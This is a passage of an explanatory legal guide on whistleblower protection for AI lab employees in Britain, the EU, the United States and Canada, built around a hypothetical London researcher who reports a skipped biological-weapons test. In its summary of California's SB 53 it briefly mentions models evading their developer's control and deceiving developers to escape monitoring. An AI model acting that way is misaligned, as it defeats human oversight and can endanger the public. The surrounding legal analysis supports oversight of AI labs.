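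Section 43H offers another route if the failure is "exceptionally serious". It does not require an earlier report or a fear of retaliation, though her belief in the truth of the information, her motive and the reasonableness of the report still matter. The government's guidance *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* notes that the legislation does not define the phrase and leaves it to the tribunal. Relying on this section is risky because the failure must actually be exceptionally serious, and her reasonable belief that it is would not be enough. A missing test of whether a model helps with biological weapons might qualify, but she should not rely on that and skip the internal report.

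The conditions for an external report still matter when the internal report was protected. The subsidiary may say that it dismissed her for writing to the California regulator rather than for her email to London. If the tribunal accepts this and finds that the California letter did not meet the conditions in section 43G or 43H, her whistleblowing claim for the dismissal will probably fail.

### When the EU AI Act binds a lab that trains elsewhere

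The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based or where it trained the model. Kodama and Chen explain that the Act's safety requirements bind any developer that used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, grants a waiver. California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, so some models may fall under only the European rules.

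If the example lab offers its Texas-trained model in France, it probably has a European duty to assess the model's most serious risks. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, sets out a way to comply. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Skipping a test may therefore breach the European rules, although the lab could try to show that it assessed the same risk another way. If the lab keeps the model off the European market, Brussels may have nothing to enforce. Koivula and Koch, in *Whistleblowing and the EU AI Act*, also consider it unclear whether whistleblower protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model.

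Article 87 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Before then, a report about an AI model could qualify for protection only if it also concerned an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

The EU amended the Act shortly before that date but did not delay Article 87. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the amending regulation came into force on 27 July. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the main rules for "high-risk" systems, such as some AI used in recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028. It does not change Article 87 or the start date for the duties on general-purpose models. The example researcher's report is about a general-purpose model, so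 the delay should not affect it.

The amendments also give the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would usually include a lab's chatbot. For these systems, the Office can order the company to give it access and to keep documents, and it can inspect business premises in the EU. These rules don't let it inspect a data centre in Texas, but it can fine a company that refuses to supply information.

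### What the AI Office's channel offers

The AI Office opened a reporting channel for insiders in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models. They can write anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether it is the right body, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

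People outside the EU can also use the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports AI insiders and advised on the channel's policies, describes the safeguards in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). Three staff members receive the reports, and the AI Office needs the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with anyone else. AIWI also points out that nobody outside can check how well this works in practice. The AI Office has a separate complaints form, but people who use it have to identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page.

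Anonymity works poorly in a small team. If only four people knew that the biological weapons test was missing, the lab may be able to guess from an inspector's question who reported it. Anonymity also makes a later claim harder, because the researcher has to connect her dismissal with her report, and a manager who never suspected her cannot have dismissed her for it. She should keep a dated copy of the report and the AI Office's confirmation somewhere lawful and safe, so she can prove what she sent if the lab identifies her.

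### Whether European protection reaches London, Tokyo or San Francisco

Besides confidentiality, the Directive gives a researcher in the lab's Dublin office the right to go straight to an authority without telling her employer first or proving that doing so was reasonable. If the lab then dismissed her, it would have to prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with the report. She would bring her claim under Irish law, because a directive binds private employers through each country's own legislation. Koivula and Koch warn that several countries have implemented the Directive poorly and that some may be slow to add the AI Act.

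On one reading, the EU Whistleblower Directive protects people whose working relationship falls under EU law. That includes people who work in the EU under a foreign contract and people outside the EU who have an EU employment contract. Citizenship makes no difference, so a French citizen working in London is not protected just because she is French.

On that test, researchers with local contracts in London, Tokyo and San Francisco can use the channel but cannot claim European protection if they lose their jobs. AIWI reaches the same conclusion about a Californian employee. The AI Office offers all of them confidentiality, but any further protection must come from the law that covers their own job. For the London researcher, the relevant provision is section 43G, with the AI Office as the foreign recipient of her disclosure. The channel's confidentiality should help her show that she acted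 reasonably.

A London researcher employed by the group's Irish company under an Irish-law contract has a better argument. On Koivula and Koch's reading, the Directive would cover her, but it has no express rule about employees working outside the EU, and an Irish tribunal would still have to decide whether Ireland's statute covered a job done in London. It would be safer for her to meet the British conditions as well.

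Companies that sign the Code of Practice make a wider promise. They commit not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks acquired through work for the company, if that person reasonably believes the information is true. The wording is not limited to Europe. But companies make this commitment to show that they comply with the AI Act, and it does not obviously give an employee a right to sue. A researcher in Tokyo who lost her job could tell the AI Office that the lab had broken the promise, and the AI Office could press the lab about it, but she should not expect compensation from the EU.

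### American awards for informants abroad

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares and other investments, pays people whose information leads to a successful case. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) puts the award at 10 to 30 per cent of the sanction, which must exceed $1 million. If the SEC collected $20 million from a lab, an informant could receive between $2 million and $6 million. Informants do not have to live in the United States, and AIWI reports that a fifth of the awards in 2021 went to people abroad.

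To report to the SEC, the researcher would need information that the lab misled investors, for example by telling them it had completed its safety tests when it had not. A missed test alone is not enough, because the SEC does not regulate AI safety. The lab can be a private company, because American rules against securities fraud also cover private sales of shares.

An award does not protect anyone's job. The SEC pays one only if it brings a case and wins or settles it, often years later, and it bases the amount on the sanction, not the informant's losses. A researcher can receive an award without losing her job, and one who does lose it may get nothing because the SEC decides not to act. Separate American rules cover retaliation, and they may not apply to a job abroad even if the employee is eligible for an award.

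Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers and found that between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. They drew their sample from lists of well-known cases, mostly American, so the figure may not hold for whistleblowers in general.

The prospect of an award could weaken a British claim. The SEC is not a prescribed person, so the report would normally have to meet section 43G or 43H, and both exclude reports made for personal gain. Section 43L allows a tribunal to disregard a reward payable under "any enactment", but in a British statute that phrase normally means British legislation, so it is unclear whether it covers an American reward scheme. Someone whose main concern is the danger she is reporting should say so in writing before she asks about money.

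### The researcher's choices, in order

Suppose the example researcher still has her job in London and has told no one what she knows. She does not have to take every step below, but the earlier steps make the later ones safer.

1. Talk to an employment lawyer. Section 43D protects what she discloses while getting legal advice, and the lawyer can check her contract and the wording of her report. It may cost money, and the model stays on sale in the meantime.

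2. Report in writing to the subsidiary and the parent. This gives her the strongest British protection and opens section 43G. However, it tells the lab who she is. If she has good evidence that it will retaliate or, where no prescribed person covers the failure, destroy records, she can consider going outside first.

3. Write to a listed British recipient, such as the Business Secretary or an MP. She gets an outside record of her concern without having to justify going over her employer's head. The recipient may decide that the matter is outside its remit, and has little power over a model in Texas.

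4. Report to California's Attorney General. This is the best choice if the lab has broken SB 53, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty. She would have to satisfy section 43G, and SB 53 itself would probably not protect her in London.

5. Use the AI Office's anonymous channel if the lab offers the model in the EU. She might do this before writing to California if the European breach is clearer or if staying anonymous matters more to her. The AI Office can investigate without knowing her name, but if the lab works out who she is, she is back to relying on British law.

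6. Send information to the SEC if the lab misled investors. She can do this anonymously through an American lawyer and may eventually receive an award. She should take British advice first, because a report made for the money could fall outside the ERA.

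## Whether American whistleblower law protects staff outside the United States

The SEC can pay an informant who lives in London, but American laws against retaliation rarely protect her job there. The United States has no general whistleblower statute. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, while private-sector workers depend on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing. The laws most likely to matter to an AI lab's staff are two federal statutes on financial misconduct, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank, and two California laws, SB 53 and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

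None of these laws specifies whether it covers jobs abroad. An American court starts with the presumption against extraterritoriality, the rule that a statute applies only inside the country unless the legislature clearly says otherwise. A British tribunal would instead look at how strongly the job is connected with Britain.

### The presumption and its two steps

Courts presume that American law does not apply to conduct abroad, because applying it there can cause friction with other countries and because Congress usually has domestic problems in mind when it legislates. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, gave these two reasons in its 2024 judgment in *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc.* (available on FindLaw).

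The modern test comes from two Supreme Court cases, neither about employment. In *Morrison v National Australia Bank* (2010), investors who had bought the bank's shares outside the United States sued over figures that a subsidiary in Florida had allegedly falsified. The Court found no clear sign that the securities fraud statute applied abroad. The alleged deception in Florida did not save the claim, because the statute was concerned with buying and selling securities in the United States. Justice Scalia wrote that some domestic activity in a case is not enough to overcome the presumption against applying American statutes abroad.

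*RJR Nabisco v European Community* (2016) set out a two-step test. The court first looks for a clear, affirmative sign that Congress meant the statute to apply abroad. If there is none, the court identifies the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates and the people or interests it protects, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus happened in the United States. If so, the claim can go ahead even if other events happened abroad; otherwise it fails, whatever else happened in the United States.

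Congress has sometimes made clear that an employment law applies abroad. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, did not cover an American working in Saudi Arabia for an American oil company. Congress amended the law the same year to protect American citizens who work abroad for American employers or for foreign companies those employers control. It has not done the same for employees who claim under Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank.

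### Retaliation claims from Latin America, Asia and Canada

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids certain companies from retaliating against employees who report fraud. Ruben Carnero, an Argentine, worked for the Argentine and Brazilian subsidiaries of Boston Scientific, an American medical-device company, under a contract governed by Argentine law. He said he lost his job for reporting that the subsidiaries had inflated their sales. He often travelled to Massachusetts to meet supervisors who, he said, continuously controlled his work.

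The First Circuit rejected Carnero's claim in *Carnero v Boston Scientific* (2006). Section 806 does not mention work abroad, although Congress had expressly made a criminal provision in the same Act apply worldwide. The court also found no sign in the legislative record that Congress had considered employees overseas. The criminal provision punishes retaliation against people who give law enforcement officers truthful information about a federal offence. It could apply to a lab that punishes an employee in London for talking to the FBI, but only prosecutors can use it, and it would not give the employee an unfair dismissal award.

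The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a separate protection for people who report securities violations. Liu Meng-Lin, who lived in Taiwan and worked for a Chinese subsidiary of the German company Siemens, claimed this protection because Siemens had shares listed in New York. In *Liu Meng-Lin v Siemens* (2014), the Second Circuit held that the protection does not apply abroad. The court did not need to decide what the provision's focus was, because essentially everything had happened outside the United States.

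The D.C. Circuit gave the fullest reasoning in *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022). Christopher Garvey, an American lawyer, worked for subsidiaries of Morgan Stanley, in Tokyo from 2006 and in Hong Kong from 2011. He told superiors in New York about suspected insider trading, market manipulation and tax fraud, and flew there to help with an internal investigation. He resigned in 2016 after a pay cut and what he described as continuing pressure. His contract specified Hong Kong law and courts.

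Garvey argued that section 806 must apply abroad because it covers foreign companies with securities registered in America. The D.C. Circuit replied that a statute can cover a foreign company without covering its employees in other countries. Garvey also pointed out that section 806 protects reports of wire fraud, which can cross borders. But an employee needs only a reasonable belief that fraud occurred, so whether the fraud statute applies abroad is irrelevant to whether the protection against retaliation does.

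Garvey also argued that the case was domestic, since Congress wanted to protect American investors and the misconduct affected American markets. The court disagreed about the statute's focus, because Section 806 forbids discrimination in "the terms and conditions of employment" and does not let anyone sue for fraud. It therefore looked at where Garvey worked and what his contract provided, and both tied his employment to Hong Kong. Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds that Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* calls the opinion careful but notes that it reveals a gap in protection at American firms with operations abroad.

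Tayo Daramola's case is the closest to that of an AI lab employee. He was a Canadian who worked remotely from Montreal for Oracle Canada, a subsidiary of a Californian software group. He led a project to install an online shop for college bookstores in Texas, Utah and Washington, and came to believe that Oracle was selling customers features it could not deliver. He reported this to Oracle America and the SEC. Oracle removed him as project manager, and his supervisor at Oracle America lowered his performance rating. He resigned and sued in California under Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and section 1102.5.

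Daramola had American supervisors, colleagues and customers, submitted his hours to Oracle America and used servers in California. The Ninth Circuit still held that his employment was in Canada, where he lived and his employer was based. His contract also chose Canadian law. The court was especially dismissive of the argument about servers, because so many people abroad connect to American computers that accepting it would almost eliminate the presumption against applying American law abroad. The same reasoning would defeat that argument if it came from an AI researcher in London who trains models on a cluster in Texas.

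### When a manager in California decides on the dismissal

The example researcher might reply that the retaliation happened in America. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids an employer to "discharge" a whistleblower, and the manager who decided to discharge her was in San Francisco. If the statute's focus is on retaliation, whether it applies seems to depend on where the retaliation took place.

Garvey made a similar argument about his superiors in New York and lost. The D.C. Circuit relied on *Nestlé USA v Doe* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that general corporate activity such as decision-making is not enough by itself to make a claim domestic. The comparison is open to question. *Nestlé* was about forced labour on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast, and a decision to dismiss a whistleblower is much closer to the wrong that section 806 forbids than the companies' decisions in America were to that forced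 labour.

However, the court in *Carnero* had already treated the involvement of American managers as insufficient, and the appeal courts agree that the location of the employment relationship decides the matter. If the managers' involvement were enough, American law would cover much of the global workforce of multinationals, because many of them approve dismissals at headquarters. The researcher's argument is respectable, but she would probably lose it in a federal court.

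The D.C. Circuit left open the possibility that an overseas employee's relationship with the American parent could sometimes be "so intertwined" that applying section 806 would be domestic. The Ninth Circuit agreed in Daramola's case, but neither court gave an example. A plausible example is someone who lives in London but has a contract with the San Francisco company itself, under Californian law, and spends long periods working in California. The contract would still help if that person worked only in London, but the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals on Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, treats the employee's permanent or principal worksite as the key factor. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Board in 2019 rejected a claim by a man named Hu, who worked entirely in China and had reported problems in his American parent company's accounts.

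### Why Sarbanes-Oxley depends on the company's securities

Even inside the United States, Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect the staff of every lab. Section 806 applies to companies that have registered a class of securities under the Securities Exchange Act or must file reports under it. It also covers those companies' contractors and agents, and any subsidiaries and affiliates whose results appear in their consolidated accounts. Congress wrote the section to protect people who invest through public markets, so coverage does not depend on a lab's size or how dangerous its models are.

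Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have listed shares. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all started as private organisations. Their coverage depends on whether the lab, or a parent that includes it in its accounts, had registered securities or a duty to file reports at the time of the retaliation. A company that goes public normally meets this condition, and one with enough shareholders may have to register without going public. Anyone can look up a company's filings in EDGAR, the SEC's free online database, where American public companies file annual reports on Form 10-K.

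Under Section 806, the report must also concern mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders. A report that a lab skipped a safety test qualifies only if the lab misled investors or paying customers about it. For an SEC award, the lab must have misled investors.

Dodd-Frank does not require the employer to have registered securities, so it can cover staff of a private lab. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v Somers* (2018) that the employee must have reported a possible securities violation to the SEC before the retaliation, so an email to a manager is not enough. An employee who did so can recover double back pay, while Sarbanes-Oxley provides ordinary back pay. Under both laws, a court can order the employer to reinstate the employee.

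### What SB 53 requires of labs

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) addresses an AI researcher's concerns much more directly. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model above the Act's threshold of 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

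A large developer must publish and follow a framework on catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, what it does if they are, how it uses outside evaluators, how it secures the model's weights, and how it manages risks from using the model internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

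When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It may not make materially false statements about following the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If the example lab skipped a promised biological weapons test and then published a summary implying that it had run the test, the researcher may have found two violations.

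However, the binding promise covers only catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. A test for biased hiring advice would not normally be covered, even if the lab described it in the same document.

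Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a deadly loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

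### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

SB 53 itself protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator who tests whether models help with weapons should qualify, but a web developer who sees the missing result in a shared folder probably does not. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but a California legislative committee's analysis lists their removal among the amendments. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late changes that narrowed eligibility.

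A covered employee can report either that the developer has broken SB 53's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe it. The report is protected if it goes to:

- California's Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over her;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

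The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators such as METR, or the Office of Emergency Services, although members of the public can report incidents to that office.

SB 53 protects reports of danger only when the risk reaches the catastrophic threshold, a limit that Sayidali and colleagues fairly criticise. A report that the lab broke its framework does not have to meet that threshold, so the example researcher would do better to describe a violation, and add the danger if she has evidence of it.

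If she sues, she must first show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. The court can order the lab to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, the court can also make the lab pay her legal fees.

Staff who are not "covered" employees under SB 53 can still use section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves for them. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reasonably believes she is reporting a breach of federal, state or local law. The report can go to a government body, someone with authority over her, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the breach. According to the employment lawyer Pearlman, a Ninth Circuit decision read the section to protect a report even if it was made to the alleged wrongdoer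 or was part of the employee's job, so a safety evaluator does not lose protection just because the lab pays her to find problems.

### Whether California's statutes cover a job in London

California has its own presumption that state laws do not govern events outside the state. The California Supreme Court applied it in *Diamond Multimedia v Superior Court* (1999) and *Sullivan v Oracle* (2011). A state law applies to such events only if the legislature clearly expressed that intention, or if it can reasonably be inferred from the law's language, purpose, subject matter or history.

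SB 53 does not mention employees outside California, and the METR guide by Kodama and Chen is probably right that the protection is for staff based in the state. A London researcher could argue otherwise, because the Act requires developers to post a notice of employees' rights in "any workplace maintained by the frontier developer" and to remind covered employees who work remotely. The researcher could add that the legislature told courts to interpret the Act liberally, and that the harm from a biological attack would not be confined to California. These arguments have some force, but the wording about workplaces and remote staff makes just as much sense if it refers only to offices and remote staff in California.

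Another problem is that SB 53 forbids retaliation by "a frontier developer", meaning the company that trained the model, but the researcher's contract is with the London subsidiary. The definition of a covered employee does not specify whose employee she must be, so she could argue that the parent retaliated against her through its manager. The lab would answer that because the statute protects employees, it applies only to people the developer employs.

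*Daramola* weighs against her claim under section 1102.5. The Ninth Circuit held that the state laws he relied on did not overcome California's presumption that its laws don't apply outside the state, and that he had not shown enough relevant conduct in California. It cited *McPherson v EF Intercultural Foundation* (2020), in which a California appeal court refused to apply state labour laws to a nonresident's work outside California, even if that work focused on people and activities inside the state.

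But the researcher has one advantage over Daramola, which is that her manager decided in San Francisco to dismiss her. The judgment in his case places his supervisors in the United States but does not find that anyone decided in California to punish him. In *Diamond Multimedia*, the California Supreme Court allowed out-of-state investors to sue over market manipulation in California because the conduct that created the liability had happened there. She could argue that the conduct that created liability for her dismissal also happened in California.

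California's courts do not have to follow a federal court's interpretation of California law, so she might prefer to make this argument in state court. Its obvious weakness is that *Diamond Multimedia* was about a securities law, while *McPherson* was about employment and gave priority to where the work was done. A California claim is worth discussing with a lawyer there, but she should not let a British deadline pass while she waits for an answer.

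### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The proposed federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced on 15 May 2025, would cover more people and more kinds of danger. It would protect employees, contractors and former staff who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to meet a minimum number of deaths. The bill also covers reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

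Because SB 53 is a state law, breaking it would not by itself count as an "AI violation", so the example researcher would have to describe the danger. She could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone at her employer with the right authority. If she won a retaliation claim, she would be entitled to reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

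The bill does not mention workers abroad. It defines an employer broadly, as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work, but in the 1991 case about Saudi Arabia the Supreme Court found similarly broad language insufficient to cover workers abroad. The bill also uses Sarbanes-Oxley's wording about discrimination in "the terms and conditions of employment". A court would probably decide that the bill has the same focus as Sarbanes-Oxley, which would leave the researcher in London unprotected. Congress could extend the bill to workers abroad by adding a sentence like the one it added to Title VII, though that sentence protects only American citizens.

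The bill has not become law. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows no progress since the bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the best chance of a vote. The amendment takes effect only if it is in the version the president signs. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

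### Whether Congress could displace SB 53

A federal law can override a state law, which lawyers call preemption. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. No federal statute had preempted it by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Three other federal actions have not cancelled it either. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules.

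Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have come closer to a workable statute. Their first draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but would leave generally applicable laws in place. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists no action after the House referred the bill to two committees.

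SB 53's duties to publish a framework and report incidents clearly fall within those areas. Whether the bill would displace them could depend on whether a duty California has already imposed counts as "new". On 19 November Trahan proposed instead keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, so that version may have better prospects there.

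Section 1102.5 should be safer, because it is a general employment law and not a rule for AI developers. SB 53's employee protections are harder to classify. If Congress removed only the safety duties, a covered employee could still report a catastrophic danger, but could no longer report the lab's breach of its framework as a violation of SB 53. A new federal duty might fill the gap, since section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations. These changes also matter to the London researcher, because her British claim may depend on which American law made the promised test compulsory.

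### American filing deadlines

Suppose, as before, that the subsidiary dismisses the example researcher on 7 December 2026 and tells her the same day. If an American statute covers her, these are the dates to work to:

| Law | Where to start | Safest last date |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Complaint to the Labor Department | 4 June 2027 |
| Dodd-Frank | Federal court | 7 December 2029 |
| Section 1102.5 | California Labor Commissioner | 7 December 2027 |
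| Section 1102.5 | Court | 7 December 2029, but one year for some penalties |
| SB 53 | Court | No limit in the Act; 7 December 2027 is cautious |

Sarbanes-Oxley gives an employee 180 days to file a complaint after learning of the retaliation. The last day would be Saturday 5 June, so she should file on Friday 4 June. Her removal from the project on 16 November has a separate deadline in May. If the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, and she did not cause the delay in bad faith, she can take the case to federal court.

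Besides its often-cited six-year limit, Dodd-Frank has a three-year limit that runs from when the employee knew, or should have known, the important facts. Someone who knows at once why she lost her job should use the shorter period. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act has the same two limits for lawsuits, but they could mislead people because a worker would first have to complain to the Labor Department within 90 days, under a procedure borrowed from aviation law.

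### The example researcher in London

If the researcher works full-time in London, the two federal statutes are very unlikely to help her. She lives and works in Britain for a British company, as Daramola did in Canada for a Canadian one. Being an American citizen would not change this, since Garvey was one and still lost. Her report is another obstacle, because she told her manager about a missing safety test rather than telling the SEC about a fraud.

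Her report fits SB 53 much better. She is responsible for assessing dangerous models, she described a broken framework, and she told someone with authority over her. She would have a strong claim if she had done the same job for the parent company in San Francisco, but it will probably fail because she works in London. Her best remaining argument is that the manager retaliated from California. Her British claim against the subsidiary should come first because it does not depend on that argument.

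### A London employee temporarily in San Francisco

Now suppose the lab sends her to San Francisco for six months. She keeps her contract with the London subsidiary and her flat in London. In the fourth month she discovers that the test is missing and tells the manager, who dismisses her while she is still working in San Francisco.

Her Californian claim is now considerably stronger. In *Sullivan*, three Oracle instructors who lived in Arizona and Colorado sometimes worked in California. The California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they worked there. The court warned that other employment laws, such as those on pay slips or holiday entitlement, might not follow the same rule, because they may reasonably depend on where someone normally works. But it is hard to describe her report and dismissal as events outside California when both took place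 in a San Francisco office. She should therefore be able to use section 1102.5 and SB 53, subject to an argument about which company employed her.

The federal position is less certain. Unlike Garvey, she did not work exclusively abroad, but the Administrative Review Board emphasises the permanent or principal worksite, and that is still probably London. Six months of full-time work in San Francisco would support a claim better than a week of meetings. A letter that assigns her to the San Francisco team, gives her an American manager and sets local working hours would strengthen her claim.

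Her claim also depends on where she is when she reports the problem and when she is dismissed. If she reports the missing test in San Francisco but the subsidiary dismisses her a month after she returns to London, the lab can argue that the retaliation affected a British job. If she makes the report from London and the manager dismisses her during a two-day visit to California, she has little beyond her presence there to connect the case to the United States. She should record where she was when she made the report and when she learned of the decision.

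Working in California does not necessarily end her British protection, so she should keep track of the seven-day deadline for interim relief. It falls almost six months before her Sarbanes-Oxley complaint would be due.

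## Staff in Toronto

A Toronto researcher whom American law does not cover has to rely on Canadian law, which protects fewer reports than British law. Neither Canada nor Ontario has a general whistleblower statute for private companies. A few statutes protect employees who report breaches of particular Canadian laws. If none of these applies, an employee fired for raising a concern can usually claim only the pay she would have earned during a proper notice period.

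### Whether provincial or federal employment law applies

Provinces normally regulate employment in Canada. Federal law covers certain industries, such as banking, airlines and telecommunications, but not usually AI labs. A lab's Toronto staff therefore come under Ontario's *Employment Standards Act, 2000*, which sets minimum terms for matters such as notice and severance pay. An engineer on a bank's AI team would instead come under the federal Canada Labour Code, which lets non-managers with a year's service challenge an unjust dismissal and ask for their job back if they complain within 90 days. Ontario gives non-union staff at private labs no equivalent right.

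The territorial rule in section 3 of the Ontario Act is simpler than the British one. The Act applies if the employee's work "is to be performed in Ontario", or if she is to work both inside and outside the province and the outside work is "a continuation" of the Ontario work. A researcher who spends nine months a year in Toronto and three in San Francisco on the same project should meet this test. The Act should also cover someone who works from home in Toronto for a lab with no Canadian office.

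The continuation rule can also work against an employee. Under Ontario's official manual, quoted in the National Law Review, doing some work in the province may not be enough if it merely continues work done elsewhere. A Californian engineer who spends two weeks in the Toronto office is therefore unlikely to gain Ontario rights. Someone who works entirely abroad meets neither part of the rule. L&E Global (2025), an alliance of employment law firms, describes a case in which an employment standards officer rejected an international remote worker's claim under section 3. The claim was against a company called Cure Data. On review, the Ontario Labour Relations Board dismissed several of the worker's arguments, according to HR Insider's *International Remote Workers and the ESA*.

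The Act excludes information technology consultants who work through their own company or registered business if their agreement states when the lab will pay them and sets a rate of at least C$60 an hour, and the lab pays that rate.

An employee cannot sign away the Act's minimum rights, so a contract clause choosing California law does not remove them. Section 4 treats companies that carry on related businesses as one employer. If the Toronto subsidiary fails to pay what the Act requires, the researcher can argue that the American parent is liable too.

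None of this protects employees who report AI safety problems. The Act's ban on reprisals protects employees who assert their rights under the Act itself, as the Government of Ontario's *Part XVIII* explains. An officer can order an employer to reinstate someone dismissed for asking for the minimum wage, but not for reporting that a model wasn't tested for biological weapons risks. Ontario's workplace safety statute has a similar ban for people who try to enforce that statute, but it concerns dangers to workers and would not normally cover the danger that a released model poses to the public.

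### Criminal Code section 425.1 and offences abroad

Section 425.1 of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) makes some retaliation a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. An employer may not punish an employee for giving information about an offence to someone whose duties include enforcing federal or provincial law, or threaten her to stop her from doing so. If a manager warns the researcher that she will lose her job if she goes to the police, he may commit the offence before she has reported anything. But if he dismisses her only because she complained to him, section 425.1 does not apply.

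The employee must believe that someone has broken, or is breaking, a "federal or provincial Act or regulation". This means Canadian law, so a breach of SB 53 does not qualify, and California's Attorney General is not the right kind of recipient for a report. Where the wrongdoing happened matters less than which law it broke. For example, Canada's statute against bribing foreign officials applies to Canadian companies that pay bribes abroad, so an employee who reports such a bribe to the Canadian police can rely on section 425.1 even if the company paid it in Texas.

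The offence must also be one by the employer or by its officers, employees or directors. If only the American parent broke Canadian law, the Toronto subsidiary could argue that the section does not cover its employee's report.

The manager's location is less of an obstacle. Section 425.1 applies to anyone in a position of authority over the employee, not just to the employer. *Libman v The Queen* (1985) concerned a telephone fraud run from Toronto against people in the United States. The Supreme Court of Canada held that Canadian courts can try an offence with a "real and substantial link" to Canada. If a manager in San Francisco dismisses an employee in Toronto, the dismissal probably has such a link.

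Even a successful prosecution would do little for the researcher financially. Section 425.1 gives her no right to sue, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges and have rarely done so under this section. The section was unchanged in the version of the Code current to 26 May 2026.

### Ontario's Securities Act

Section 121.6 of Ontario's *Securities Act* (1990) gives the strongest protection. It covers employees, directors and contractors who report to the company itself, the Ontario Securities Commission or the police. The worker must reasonably believe that the conduct violates Ontario securities law. A confidentiality agreement cannot stop her from going to the Commission, and if she sues, the company has to prove that it did not retaliate.

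The section does not require the conduct to have happened in Ontario. Suppose the parent raises money from an Ontario pension fund and falsely tells it that the Texas-trained model passed every promised test. The Act forbids a company from making statements that it knows, or ought to know, are materially misleading and that would reasonably be expected to significantly affect the value of its securities. The researcher could then reasonably believe that the parent, acting from San Francisco, broke Ontario law. If the parent skipped the test but told investors nothing about it, she would find it much harder to identify a breach.

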